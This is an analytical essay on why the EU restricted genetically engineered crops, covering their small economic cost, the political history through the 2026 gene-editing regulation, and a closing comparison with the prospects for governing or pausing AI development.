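In the high case, European farmers adopt five engineered crops as fully as American farmers have, on 90 percent of the area, and earn the full gains that Brookes reports. The gain for maize combines the gain from insect resistance ($85) with the American gain from herbicide tolerance ($33). The areas for the other crops are round numbers.

| Crop | EU area (million hectares) | Gain per hectare | Yearly gain at 90 percent adoption |
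|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | 15.1 | $118 | $1,604 million |
| Oilseed rape | 6 | $64 | $346 million |
| Sugar beet | 1.5 | $146 | $197 million |
| Soybeans | 1 | $147 | $132 million |
| Cotton | 0.3 | $206 | $56 million |
| Total | 23.9 | | $2,335 million |

EU farms produce about €530 billion ($570 billion) worth of goods a year, and the EU's GDP is about €18 trillion ($19 trillion), at $1.08 to the euro.

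| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly loss to farmers | €140 million | €2.2 billion |
| Share of EU farm output | 0.03 percent | 0.4 percent |
| Share of EU GDP | 0.0008 percent | 0.012 percent |

The loss could be smaller than the low case. One analysis of yields in Germany, Spain and South Africa from 2002 to 2007 found no difference between Bt and conventional maize, and Spanish farmers have planted less Bt maize since 2013 although they can legally buy it. The loss could also exceed the high case, which leaves out the roughly 29 percent of the total gain that seed companies and their distributors keep in rich countries. Adding their share would raise the loss to about €3 billion, and some of that share would have gone to European companies.

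The calculation also leaves out the time farmers would have saved, lost research jobs and products that nobody developed. It leaves out offsetting factors too, such as the cost of keeping engineered and conventional harvests apart and the value many Europeans put on not growing the crops. Even if the true loss were three times the high case, it would be about 1.2 percent of farm output and 0.04 percent of GDP.

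### How strong the competitive penalty was

Europe's loss was small relative to its economy, and it probably did not grow much from year to year. Hansen and Wingender found that yields rose for about ten years after approval and then levelled off relative to other crops, once most farmers had adopted the technology. A country that abstains from such a technology falls behind by a fixed amount, unlike Japan under the shoguns, which fell further behind every decade. Newer traits may have widened Europe's gap a little, since Brookes finds larger gains from later generations of seed.

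Trade reduced Europe's losses further. Europe imported engineered soy for its livestock, so its meat and dairy farmers benefited from the technology without anyone planting it at home. Any fall in world prices hurt European maize growers but helped everyone who bought feed. Since the EU imports more maize and soybeans than it exports, it probably gained from cheaper crops overall. Dafoe's mechanism is much weaker for a traded commodity than for guns, because a rival's better maize seed can make a country's food cheaper, while a rival's better weapons make it less safe.

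Subsidies protected the growers who lost income. The EU spends roughly €55 billion a year on its farm policy, about 25 times the high estimate of the loss. That averages about €350 per hectare of farmland, compared with a gain of about €110 per hectare from maize with both traits. Payments vary widely between farms, but most direct payments depend on land area and hardly at all on yield. A French farmer who could not plant Bt maize earned less than they could have with it, but was unlikely to go out of business as a result.

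The low cost helps to explain why Europe could abstain from engineered crops for so long, as the competition-dependent thesis predicts. It does not explain why Europe wanted to abstain, or show that a high cost would have changed its policy. Testing the effect of a high cost requires evidence from countries that faced a larger loss.

Those countries support the thesis much less. Hansen and Wingender estimate that bans cost the world $69 billion in lost crop output in 2019, and that sub-Saharan Africa lost the most relative to the size of its economies. Most African governments kept their bans anyway. India allows engineered cotton but not engineered maize, although its potential yield gain from maize is far larger than any available in Europe. Hansen and Wingender also observe that few countries change their policy once they have set it. Their *Online Appendix* (2022) compares countries that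 approved the crops with countries that did not on 13 characteristics, including income, pesticide use and the size of the farm sector. All 13 either date from before 1996 or describe climate and land. None differed by a statistically significant amount, so a country's potential gain seems to have had little to do with its choice.

One reason is that competition can also favor a ban, since a country that adopts an engineered crop can lose foreign customers, as American wheat growers feared. The same fear partly explains the African bans. In 2012 Mexico permitted engineered soybeans but withdrew the permission almost immediately, because honey producers feared losing European customers. Dafoe's theory allows for pressure from richer rivals, but in these cases the richer party had refused the crops.

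## Political histories: why Europe's rules lasted and what changed them in 2026

Europe could refuse engineered crops because it lost little by doing so. This small loss does not explain why Europeans wanted to refuse them, or why the EU relaxed its rules for some of them in 2026. Nor does it show whether the law kept the crops out or only formalized a decision that voters, shops and farm ministers had already made.

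The dates suggest that politics produced Europe's stricter laws, which later became a cause of its refusal. The EU approved several crops under Directive 90/220 in the 1990s, including MON810, but from about 1998 it approved none under the same text, so something other than the law must have stopped the approvals. Governments wrote the stricter laws of 2001 and 2003 after the halt had begun, partly as a condition for ending it. Those laws then kept approval slow and costly for two decades, even as public worry faded.

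### Why approvals stopped

The best-known explanation is mad cow disease. In March 1996 the British government admitted, after years of reassurance, that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef. The first American shipments of engineered soybeans arrived late that year, and the French newspaper *Libération* ran a headline about "mad soya". *Making Europe unsafe for agbiotech* (Levidow 2009) describes how campaigners presented both as products of industrial farming and careless officials. The scandal particularly hurt the European Commission, which a European Parliament report accused of covering up the disease to protect the beef market. In January 1997 the Commission nevertheless approved an insect-resistant maize, Bt176, over the objections of most governments, and the Parliament denounced the approval that April.

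Mad cow disease explains the anger of the late 1990s, but governments disagreed about engineered crops before 1996. In the early 1990s, Denmark and Austria objected when Britain cleared a herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape, as van Zwanenberg recounts in *The unravelling of technocratic orthodoxy?*. British regulators accepted that the crop might produce resistant weeds and lead to more spraying, but they classed these as problems for farmers, not environmental harm. Denmark counted extra spraying as harm because it relied on groundwater for drinking and was trying to keep farm chemicals out of it. Both governments accepted that these effects were possible, so more field data could not have settled whether they counted as environmental harm.

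Other governments also had farm policies to protect. Austria promoted organic farming to help its small farms survive, and Italy's parliament subsidised local specialities. Levidow reports that Italian officials kept blocking trials and approvals after a right-wing government that included strong supporters of biotechnology took office.

Sheila Jasanoff built a general explanation from such differences in *Designs on Nature* (2005). She argued that American regulators saw biotechnology as a set of products, British regulators saw a process that needed watching, and German regulators saw a state programme that needed a legal basis. The court ruling against Hoechst's insulin factory fits her account. But a permanent European culture of caution cannot be the whole explanation, because until about 1990 the United States often regulated health and environmental risks more strictly than Europe,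 as the political scientist David Vogel showed in *The Politics of Precaution* (2012). He attributes the reversal to public alarm, the views of powerful politicians and how officials judged risk, all of which can change within a few years.

Supermarkets probably did more than any approval decision to keep engineered ingredients out of European food. The large chains sold their own-brand products on quality, so they were vulnerable to customer complaints. In 1998 the EU required a label on food with more than a small amount of detectable engineered content. Levidow reports that by 1999 the chains had removed such ingredients from their own brands rather than print the label. American shops never faced that choice, because the FDA required no label.

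Retailers' decisions cannot explain why Europe refused to grow engineered maize for animal feed. Spanish farmers sold MON810, a Bt maize, as feed without a price penalty. France's largest farm union wanted Bt maize too, although the smaller Confédération paysanne campaigned against it as a threat to peasant farming. French farmers who tried the crop stopped because their government banned it.

### Whether industry or voting rules kept the crops out

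Graff and Zilberman, with Gal Hochman, proposed a different cause in 2009. European companies were strong in pesticides, while American ones, above all Monsanto, led in engineered traits. Bt seed replaces insecticides, and glyphosate-tolerant seed replaces other weedkillers. Slow approvals therefore protected European companies' pesticide sales and gave those companies less reason to fight for the technology.

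The public record gives little support to the theory that Europe's rules lasted because delay benefited European companies. Syngenta pursued approval of its Bt11 maize for thirteen years, and BASF sued the Commission over its starch potato, which would be odd if they benefited from delay. Their private lobbying could have differed from their public applications, but later events also count against the theory. Bayer bought Monsanto in 2018 and so acquired the traits that European rules keep out. If company interests decided the matter, the EU should since have come under strong pressure to admit those traits, yet the 2026 reform left the rules for transgenic crops unchanged.

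The EU's voting rules are a more plausible cause. In *Genes, Trade, and Regulation* (2003), the political scientist Thomas Bernauer argued that the EU's structure let strict governments pull the others towards their own standards, while American federal agencies gave individual states no such opportunity. The moratorium seems to support his argument. In June 1999 the environment ministers of Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. They represented only five of the fifteen member states, but together had enough votes to prevent a qualified majority.

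Even so, a minority of governments could not have stopped the crops alone. When governments deadlocked, the decision went back to the Commission, which had used that power to approve Bt176 in 1997 but chose not to use it after 1999. Opponents also sometimes outnumbered supporters. In the 2009 vote on Bt11, they cast more votes than the supporters. The same year, 22 of the 27 governments voted to let Austria and Hungary keep their bans on growing MON810. In 2014, 19 of 28 opposed another insect-resistant maize, Pioneer's 1507, and only five supported it.

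The voting rules mattered more for the laws themselves. Replacing a directive also takes a qualified majority, which makes whichever law is already in force hard to replace. This helps explain why the law outlasted much of the public hostility that produced it.

Robert Paarlberg, an American political scientist who favours engineered crops, emphasises when opposition to them formed. He compares them with three other technologies that the public came to dislike: the high-yielding wheat and rice of the 1960s, industrial farming and synthetic chemicals (Paarlberg, 2023, in *Sustainable Food and Farming*). Farmers had already done well with those three by the time critics organised, and they refused to give them up. Critics of engineered crops organised before most farmers had tried the seed, so governments could block it without taking anything away.

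Spain fits this account, because its farmers began planting insect-resistant maize in 1998 and have kept the right to do so, but Romania is an exception, because its farmers had to give up engineered soybeans when the country joined the EU. Early adoption makes a ban harder, but Romania stood to gain much more from EU membership than from keeping the crop.

### What the World Trade Organization condemned

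The first outside challenge to Europe's rules came in May 2003, when the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members can win the right to retaliate with tariffs. In September 2006, a WTO panel found that the EU had applied a general moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003, causing "undue delay", which WTO rules forbid. It also found undue delay in 24 of 27 individual applications.

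The panel also ruled against nine bans that Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg had placed on EU-approved crops. EU scientific committees had assessed these crops and found no grounds for the bans, and the governments had not produced risk assessments that justified them.

But the panel did not decide whether engineered crops were safe or equivalent to conventional ones. It did not rule that the EU had to stop requiring approval before sale, and the three complainants had not challenged the legislation itself. The EU could therefore comply by processing applications, which it had resumed in 2004. The EU did not appeal. Canada settled in 2009 and Argentina in 2010, and the United States reserved its right to retaliate but never used it.

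The WTO case put far more pressure on Europe over imports than over farming, because American exporters lost money when the EU refused a shipment of maize but lost little when French farmers could not sow it. The EU went on to approve many crops for import and almost none for cultivation. The case is weak evidence that Europe could withstand determined economic pressure, because the complainants had little reason to press for cultivation.

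National bans survived the ruling but were legally weak, because EU law allowed them only if there was new evidence of risk. France's highest administrative court struck down the French ban on MON810 in 2011 and again in 2013, and the government imposed a new one each time.

### The 2015 opt-out

The EU solved this problem in March 2015 with Directive 2015/412, which let governments ban cultivation for other reasons, such as land use, farm policy or social and economic effects, while EFSA continued to judge safety. A government could also ask a company, through the Commission, to leave the country out of an approval. For crops already approved or awaiting a decision, it could do this until 3 October 2015 without giving a reason.

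Seventeen countries excluded their whole territory: Austria, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Denmark, France, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Poland and Slovenia. Belgium excluded Wallonia, and Britain excluded Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The companies did not contest the requests. By then they had little to lose in these countries, since few farmers there had ever grown an engineered crop.

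The Commission also proposed letting governments ban the use of imported engineered food and feed, and the Parliament rejected this the same autumn. Livestock farmers depended on imported soy, and differing national bans would have broken up the single market in feed. European politicians were willing to let individual countries end cultivation, but not to give up the imports that kept the economic cost of doing so low.

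### The 2018 ruling

The dispute over gene editing reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, through a French case about older crops. The Confédération paysanne and other groups had sued over herbicide-tolerant plants that breeders had made by mutation, which French law exempted from GMO rules. The French court asked the Court of Justice how far the exemption went. In January 2018 Advocate General Michal Bobek, an adviser to the Court of Justice, concluded that it could cover newer methods of mutagenesis if they left no foreign DNA behind. On 25 July the judges disagreed and confined the exemption to methods with a long safety record.

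The law was therefore open to two readings, and the judges could have placed many edited plants outside GMO rules ten years before legislators will do so. This is the clearest European case of a single decision changing a technology's path for a decade. The ruling did not settle the argument, which *Precaution, Responsible Innovation and Beyond* (2018) traces to a much older disagreement over what Europeans expect from farm biotechnology. It argues that neither risk assessment nor later efforts to involve the public could replace a political decision.

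### How the EU changed its rules

In November 2019 the member states asked the Commission to study the ruling's consequences. The study, published in April 2021, concluded that GMO law did not suit plants made by certain new techniques, because its requirements were disproportionate to the likely risks and inspectors could not always enforce it. The Commission proposed a separate law for these plants on 5 July 2023.

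The proposal then stalled for more than two years, largely over patents. In 2024 the European Parliament demanded a ban on patenting the plants because small breeders feared that a few large companies would control the traits they needed. Denmark, one of the most persistent objectors in the 1990s, chaired the final negotiations for the member states. They reached a deal with the Parliament on 4 December 2025, according to Managing IP's *EU provisionally approves framework for new genomic technique plants from 2028* (2026). Patents stayed legal, but in exchange developers must declare the patents that cover an NGT-1 plant, and the Commission will oversee a voluntary code on licensing and study the effects on small breeders.

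When the governments voted on 21 April 2026, 18 of the 27 were in favour, according to Inf'OGM's *EU Council approves deregulation of GMOs/NGTs* (2026). They represented 66.59 percent of the EU's population, above the 65 percent threshold. The text would have failed without France, which has about 15 percent of the population and had changed its position. Losing the vote of a country the size of Greece or Portugal would also have defeated it.

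Comparing this vote with the 2015 opt-outs shows how far governments separated edited plants from transgenic ones.

| Position in 2015 | For the 2026 text | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded cultivation nationwide (17 countries) | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Did not, or only in one region (10 countries) | 7 | 2 | 1 |

Countries that had kept out transgenic crops supported the reform almost as often as the others. Denmark, France, Italy and Poland had excluded MON810 but voted to relax the rules on gene editing. Romania and Slovakia had not opted out, and their farmers had once grown MON810, but both countries voted against the reform.

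*Draft Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques* (Council of the European Union, 2026) records the opponents' reasons. Austria, Croatia, Hungary, Slovakia and Slovenia objected to the lack of labels on food. Croatia and Hungary also wanted the right to ban any edited plant from their fields. Hungary added that the text sorts plants by the number and size of the changes to their DNA rather than by their new properties or risks. This resembles the American objection to European law, but Hungary drew the opposite conclusion and wanted every plant assessed.

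Industry was more united than in the 1990s. Thirty organisations from across the food chain welcomed the regulation, according to ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026), and Agriland reports that the main EU farm lobby, Copa-Cogeca, called it a landmark decision. Food companies had less reason to worry than in 1999 because NGT-1 ingredients need no label that might put shoppers off. Consumer groups objected to the lack of labels. Luigi Tozzi of Safe Food Advocacy Europe complained of "invisible and undetectable" plants in AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026).

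### What edited plants will need from 2028

The Parliament approved the text without amendment on 17 June 2026. It entered into force on 16 July and applies from 17 July 2028. The main requirements below come from the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) and the European Commission's *Implementation Strategy for Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* (2026).

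| | NGT-1 | NGT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before trial or sale | Official confirmation that the plant meets the criteria | Consent for a trial, authorisation for sale |
| Risk assessment | None | Required, but adapted to the plant |
| Monitoring after sale | None specific to the plant | Required unless regulators waive it |
| Labels | Seed only | Seed, food and feed |
| National bans on growing it | No | Yes |
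| Use in organic farming | No | No |

Under NGT-1, breeders can delete any length of DNA. They can also insert a whole gene from a species that the crop could cross with, provided they do not disrupt the plant's own genes. A potato with a blight-resistance gene from a wild relative could therefore qualify, but a plant that tolerates weedkillers or makes a known insecticide cannot.

Before a field trial, the developer applies to a national authority, which has 30 working days to report on whether the plant qualifies as NGT-1. Other governments and the Commission then have 20 days to object. If nobody does, the authority must decide within 10 working days, so an uncontested case takes about eleven weeks. If someone objects, the Commission consults EFSA and prepares a decision within 45 working days. Objections can concern only whether the plant meets the legal definition, so a government can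 no longer hold up an NGT-1 plant over farm policy or doubts about the technique.

The Commission plans to adopt the detailed rules for these checks in the first quarter of 2028. The Parliament and the member states then have two months to object and can extend this by two more, so the objection period could run past the July start date.

Transgenic crops remain under the old law. The European Parliament and Council cite the possible risks of the inserted genes and find "no indication" that the existing requirements need to change. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) also lists farm animals and micro-organisms among the reform's gaps, because gene-edited ones gained no new route to approval.

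### Court challenges and the British law

Slovakia has asked the Court of Justice to review the regulation, and the German organic breeders Dottenfelder Bio-Saat and others have filed their own case at the EU's General Court, according to GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*. Slovakia's case matters more for now because a member state can challenge any EU law, while private parties must first show that a general law affects them individually, and most fail. Neither case suspends the regulation unless judges order it.

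Britain changed its rules before the EU did. After leaving the EU, it passed the Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act in March 2023, which took many edited plants out of GMO law. The detailed rules took effect in late 2025 and apply only in England (Portas 2026, *Meet your new gene edited food*). In June 2026 a High Court judge ruled that ministers had received wrong advice about their powers to require labels and tracing (Case 2026, *Minister misled on gene editing labelling rules*). Within weeks the government decided to keep its policy of not requiring labels, GMWatch's *Court papers reveal Defra’s secret bid* reports, and the case was due back in court in November to settle the remedy.

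Trade may limit England's rules more than the courts do. British negotiators wanted an exception for edited crops in a deal to ease food trade with the EU, according to *High Court ruling on gene editing puts SPS deal at risk* (Clarke, 2026). Under the agreement, England keeps its own system until 2028, and what follows is uncertain, according to *Has agri-food innovation taken a bullet?* (Morrison, 2026). If England then adopts the EU's stricter version, the larger market will have pulled a more permissive neighbour back towards regulation. Competition for customers would favour the restrictive rule, as with American wheat.

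### Was the change inevitable?

In *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026), an article on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog, Alexandra Molitorisová and Aleksandra Hubar-Kołodziejczyk argue that the reform had to come because the technology had matured while Europeans' perception of its risks lagged behind. Their best evidence is that the old law made approval impossible in practice for many edited plants. It required applicants to supply a test that could identify their plant, and nobody can make such a test for these plants. They add that few Europeans now fear engineered food and that regulators have decades of reassuring experience. They also note that in 1992 Europe's consumer association accepted that a faster procedure could follow once such experience existed.

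The experience they cite comes mostly from transgenic crops, however, which farmers have grown for thirty years. If maturity had driven the reform, the EU should have relaxed its rules on those crops first. Instead, it relaxed the rules on the newer technique. Similarity to conventional breeding explains the choice better, because it made edited plants harder to police and easier for politicians to defend.

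The difficulty of detection is the strongest part of the inevitability thesis. A government that bans something its inspectors cannot find depends on honest paperwork. The 2026 regulation still bans NGT-1 plants from organic farming, although no laboratory can reliably identify them there, and relies on seed labels and records. Austria complained that this would be expensive without labels along the whole chain. Legislators could have extended the same approach to all food at a higher cost, so the limits of testing made the old rules harder to keep but not impossible.

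Fear of falling behind does not explain the timing well either. The regulation's preamble mentions competitiveness and the EU's "strategic autonomy", as the competition-dependent thesis would predict. But according to Levidow, the Commission made much the same case in the 1990s, calling biotechnology essential to the survival of European farming and food companies, and the moratorium followed anyway. The argument may have had more force by 2026, with China well ahead in gene-editing patents, but the regulation still needed a court ruling that many governments disliked, a change of position in France and a compromise on patents to pass by less than two percentage points.

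Molitorisová and Hubar-Kołodziejczyk themselves call the reform conservative, which supports the rival reading that Europe's politics changed only in part. The rules on transgenic crops date from 1990. Governments tightened them in 2001 and 2003, and in 2015 reinforced the right to refuse cultivation. Even opponents who regard the 2026 reform as a defeat agree that the older restrictions survived. GMWatch's *Review 606* says industry won deregulation for new GMOs but has not been able to roll back the rules on existing ones.

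The old rules appear to have delayed edited plants by about ten years, from the court's ruling to the start of the new rules. They still apply to transgenic crops, contrary to the delay-only thesis. The difference between the two sets of rules also gives European breeders a lasting reason to edit a plant's own genes, or use genes from its close relatives, instead of inserting genes from other species.

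## Comparisons between engineered crops and AI

Europe kept most engineered crops out of its fields for almost thirty years, and in a few cases its refusal helped keep them off the market elsewhere. Since about 2019, people who want governments to slow or redirect artificial intelligence have drawn encouragement from this history, while others have argued that AI is too valuable for any government to hold back. Enough time has passed to check some of their forecasts.

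### What writers on AI took from the history

*Genetically Modified Organisms: A Precautionary Tale for AI Governance* is a paper from AI Pulse, a project at UCLA's law school. Its abstract doesn't name the technology it describes, and without the title a reader could easily take it for AI. Mostly American companies developed the technology with the help of public research money, most scientists consider it safe, and some commentators warn of a planetary catastrophe. But regulation can affect two technologies differently even when they raise the same hopes and fears, because its effect depends on how much people lose by doing without the technology and how easily they can copy it.

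*U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares AI with engineered food and nanotechnology because the public has to rely on experts to judge the risks of all three, so attitudes depend heavily on trust in institutions. The paper cites one study in which people wanted government regulation if they trusted the government more than large companies, and another in which general distrust was associated with support for regulation, even where people thought officials were corrupt. Europe after mad cow disease looks more like the second case.

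*Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by Matthijs Maas on Verfassungsblog, describes technologies that people delayed or abandoned, often after contemporaries had called them inevitable. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered. Maas argues that people underestimate how common such restraint is because few remember the weapons that were never built.

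The essay's examples do not include engineered crops. They show that technologies are sometimes restrained, but not how often, because nobody has counted the technologies that went ahead despite efforts to stop them. Some examples are also doubtful, such as a 250-year firearms ban in Tokugawa Japan, where, by Dafoe's account, villagers kept plenty of guns. Many of the other examples were military projects whose only customer was the government that cancelled them.

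Maas did not expect restraint to be easy for AI. Past cases of restraint often involved a long wait for an uncertain payoff with nothing to sell in the meantime, control by one institution, or public aversion. Maas judged all of these factors to be weaker for AI. The essay appeared in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Companies have since sold a series of intermediate products, so the assessment has held up well on that factor.

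The most detailed comparison with crops dates from 2023. A researcher on a summer programme about existential risk examined whether protests could bring about a pause in American AI development within about five years, spending 70 to 80 hours on the history of the European protests and surveying six historians. The researcher disclosed having taken part in AI protests.

Several findings were encouraging for protesters. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to engineered crops rose from 46 to 65 percent in France and from 51 to 81 percent in Greece. Small demonstrations got a lot of press. The campaigners also beat a rich industry. Monsanto alone spent $5 million on one European advertising campaign in 1998. In American polls in 2023, 61 to 69 percent of adults supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development.

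The main obstacle to pausing AI was a lack of political allies. Green parties sat in several European governments in the late 1990s, but no party in power in 2023 wanted a pause. Boycotts also looked less promising than they had for engineered crops, because AI companies did not yet rely on profits and people used their products for too many different things. The study concluded that a pause was possible but would be hard to win soon.

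In a companion piece, the same researcher estimated that protests raised the probability of Europe's moratorium by 30 to 50 percentage points. The estimate is a personal judgement made after a few hours' reading on each of several cases, and a single event cannot yield a probability that precise. Farm policy, voting rules and mad cow disease also made the moratorium more likely.

The US has not paused AI development, and the lack of allies predicted this better than the polls did. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) notes that AI developers, including many who had signed it, promptly ignored a 2023 open letter calling for a moratorium. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that AI needed few constraints and dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", according to the Center for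 American Progress' *Regulating AI in the Evolving Transatlantic Landscape*.

The study's comparison of lobbying became outdated even faster. It judged that AI companies were probably spending less on lobbying than the biotechnology industry had in the 1990s, and warned that this could change. American biotechnology companies spent about $140 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2003. Organisations that lobbied Washington on AI spent $957 million on lobbying in 2023 alone, though this includes their lobbying on other subjects.

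Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reached the opposite conclusion in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. They asked whether AI that could replace most human labour would lift world economic growth above 30 percent a year, and whether regulation could prevent this. They judged it "unlikely" that regulation would, meaning a probability of 10 to 33 percent on their scale.

Their main reason is the size of the potential economic gain. In one of their models, machines do 90 percent of all tasks at almost no cost, people concentrate on the remaining tenth, and output rises a hundredfold. They concede that the model assumes unlimited input from machines. If AI supplied only nine times as much input as people do now, the gain could not exceed tenfold. Even a tenfold gain would be far larger than anything seed companies ever offered governments.

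Erdil and Besiroglu also expect limits on AI training to become harder to enforce. By two estimates, the computing power needed for a given result in computer vision halved every nine or every 16 months. At those rates, a system that needs a giant data centre today would need a tenth of the computing power in two and a half to four and a half years. They therefore take nuclear arms control as their model for AI, because governments cooperate on it but have not completely stopped proliferation.

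Erdil and Besiroglu later wrote the 2025 determinist essay with Barnett. Both works rely on Britain's failed ban on exporting machinery, so they should not count as separate evidence. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that there are few, if any, historical examples of governments regulating a technology that could raise output tenfold. Their forecast covers the rest of this century and remains untested.

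### Eight features of the analogy

How well the crop record applies to AI depends on how far AI shares the features that allowed Europe to refuse engineered crops. The table compares the two technologies on these features. The last column shows whether each feature makes AI easier or harder for a government to restrict than engineered crops.

| Feature | Engineered crops | AI | Restriction compared with crops |
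|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Sprays, conventional seed, imported grain | Human labour, ordinary software | Harder as AI improves |
| Penalty for abstaining | Hundredths of a percent of GDP | Unknown, possibly growing every year | Harder |
| Military value | Almost none | High | Harder for one bloc |
| Visible benefit | Little for shoppers | Plain to users | Harder to ban existing products |
| Speed of change | Eight to 16 years per product | Months between models | Harder, but a delay matters more |
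| Cost of entry | Over $100 million for a global trait | Very high at the frontier, low behind it | Easier at the frontier, for a time |
| Copying | One growing season | Minutes, once weights are public | Harder after release |
| Suppliers | A few large firms | A few large firms, mostly American | Easier for the US, harder for others |

European farmers managed with the substitutes in the table. A country that refused AI could likewise employ people instead and import goods that other countries had made with AI. This would work tolerably well while AI added only a little to what workers did. It would become expensive if AI could do most of their work, because human labour would then cost many times as much as AI.

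The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* (2026) recommends a different kind of substitute, urging governments to ensure that businesses can easily switch to non-American models in non-American data centres. The ability to switch protects a country against an American cut-off but does not help one that wants to do without AI. It also makes it harder for any single government to restrict the technology, because customers can go elsewhere.

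The biggest difference between engineered crops and AI is probably how much a region loses by refusing the technology. Europe's farm losses came to about 0.012 percent of GDP a year by the high estimate, and they probably did not keep growing. If refusing AI slowed an economy's growth by one percentage point a year, after ten years the economy would be about 9 percent poorer than it could have been, a loss more than 700 times as large. Nobody knows whether AI will add that much to growth. But the crop record contains no case of a rich region accepting a loss of that size, so we cannot infer from it how long Europe would have kept refusing engineered crops if its losses had been that large.

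AI's military value makes abstaining from it more dangerous, as well as more expensive, than abstaining from engineered crops. Europe could ignore American maize without worrying about its defence. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* reports that xAI quickly agreed to let the American military use its Grok model on classified systems, despite officials' concerns about its security. The article also predicts that the Trump administration will have to back down in a contract dispute because Anthropic's Claude is so embedded in government systems. Although this prediction comes from an opinion piece, the dispute is a small example of a government finding it hard to give up even one supplier.

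The rivalry may also affect crops. The campaign group Testbiotech (2026) warns that the United States and China see the combination of AI and genetic engineering as decisive for military supremacy, and that the EU relaxed its approach to gene-edited plants partly to compete with them. The regulation's references to "strategic autonomy" are consistent with this claim. But the reform passed by less than two percentage points after years of argument over patents and labels, which suggests that governments did not treat it as a strategic emergency.

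AI has visible benefits, which makes it more like medical biotechnology than engineered food. Medical biotechnology consistently has more public support than engineered food, as the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, also found. Shoppers gained almost nothing from herbicide-tolerant soybeans, while hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots every week by 2025, so a government that banned chatbots would be taking something away from voters.

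Limits on training future models would not, at least at first, take away anything people already use. Paarlberg's point about farmers who had not yet tried engineered seed applies here, because users of today's chatbots have not tried the next generation. Using AI also does not guarantee support for it, since a 2023 YouGov poll found that people who used AI tools more often were also more worried about them. Visible benefits therefore protect deployed products from regulation better than they protect research on more capable ones.

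Regulatory delay keeps an engineered crop out of EU fields, because the crop is illegal until the authorities approve it. Most software is legal until somebody forbids it, so delay gives it time to spread. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) concludes that AI governance must work at "software speed", which would be much faster than the eight years the EU took to revise its rules after the 2018 ruling on gene editing.

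Governments could require approval for AI models as they do for engineered crops, but Carpenter and Ezell concluded in *An FDA for AI?* that approval rules would suit frontier AI poorly if applied in a simple way. However, a given delay would hold AI back more than crops, because AI develops faster. A two-year delay hardly matters to a maize breeder whose product takes 16 years, but it could hold back several generations of AI models.

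The cost of entry depends on what a developer is trying to build. Vermeer notes that nuclear technology and advanced AI both require enormous resources and expertise, so regulators have few organisations to watch. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* emphasises how cheaply AI spreads once developers release a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and puts the barriers to entry far below those for nuclear technology. Both are right, because training a leading model is expensive but running or adapting an existing one is cheap. Limits on training could therefore work until the cost of reaching a dangerous level of capability falls.

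The history of engineered crops suggests that approval costs would matter less for AI than training costs. A leading AI company can spread approval costs over hundreds of millions of customers, much as a maize company spreads them over millions of hectares. If AI rules followed the pattern of crop rules, they would mostly discourage small developers and specialised products and have little effect on the most widely used models.

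Seeds and model weights are both expensive to create and cheap to reproduce, so the history of engineered crops is relevant to AI. Europe managed to restrict these crops even though seeds copy themselves. But a soybean farmer can multiply saved seed perhaps fiftyfold in a season, in a field where an inspector can test the plants, whereas anyone with a model's weights can copy them in minutes and run them out of sight.

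AI agents are programs that carry out tasks on their own. Clark (2026) argued in *Import AI 443* that once freely available models can support capable agents, control through proprietary platforms "drops to zero" and agents multiply as far as the available computing power allows. Clark has a commercial interest here, because he co-founded Anthropic, which sells access to its models and does not release their weights. Still, the American experience with encryption supports his argument. Vermeer describes how the US government restricted exports of strong encryption for two decades, yet motivated users got it anyway and American software companies lost customers abroad.

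The argument applies only to weights that have escaped or that a developer has released. A model that a company runs on its own servers is more like hybrid maize, which farmers have to buy again each year because saved seed performs poorly. The company can withdraw such a model, change it or refuse to serve a country, so the distinction matters a great deal to regulators.

Supply is concentrated in both industries. Monsanto, Syngenta and Aventis had about half the market for engineered seed in the late 1990s. Buyers also had power, and a few food companies ended the NewLeaf potato by refusing to buy it. The 2023 study of protests argued that the United States could impose a temporary pause on AI by itself because it has so much control over the hardware. The Economist similarly describes control over the models themselves as an immense power that Donald Trump is unlikely to share. Europe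 is in a weaker position because it can refuse to buy but has much less influence over what others produce.

### Three separate questions

People who cite engineered crops in arguments about AI often treat three questions as one: whether one bloc can keep a technology out, whether it can change what others build, and whether a few leading countries acting together could change the most advanced work anywhere.

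The crop record clearly shows that regulation can keep a technology out. Europe kept engineered crops out of its fields for decades, though not out of its animal feed. *Prospects for Transatlantic Cooperation*, from ITIF, an American think tank critical of European regulation, calls this a disaster. It argues that academic laboratories abandoned the field, that companies moved most of their assets to the Americas, and that Europe became the world's largest importer of engineered commodity crops until China overtook it. Europe does import these crops in large amounts, but the trial records suggest that much of the lost research stopped instead of moving abroad.

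Europe's restriction on engineered crops also outlasted the conditions that produced it. Breakthrough Institute's *Global Shifts in Plant Biotech Regulations* (2026) welcomes 2026 as the year when farming began to escape decades of precautionary rules, yet the EU has not changed its law on transgenic crops. AI rules could become just as hard to remove once officials and companies have adapted to them.

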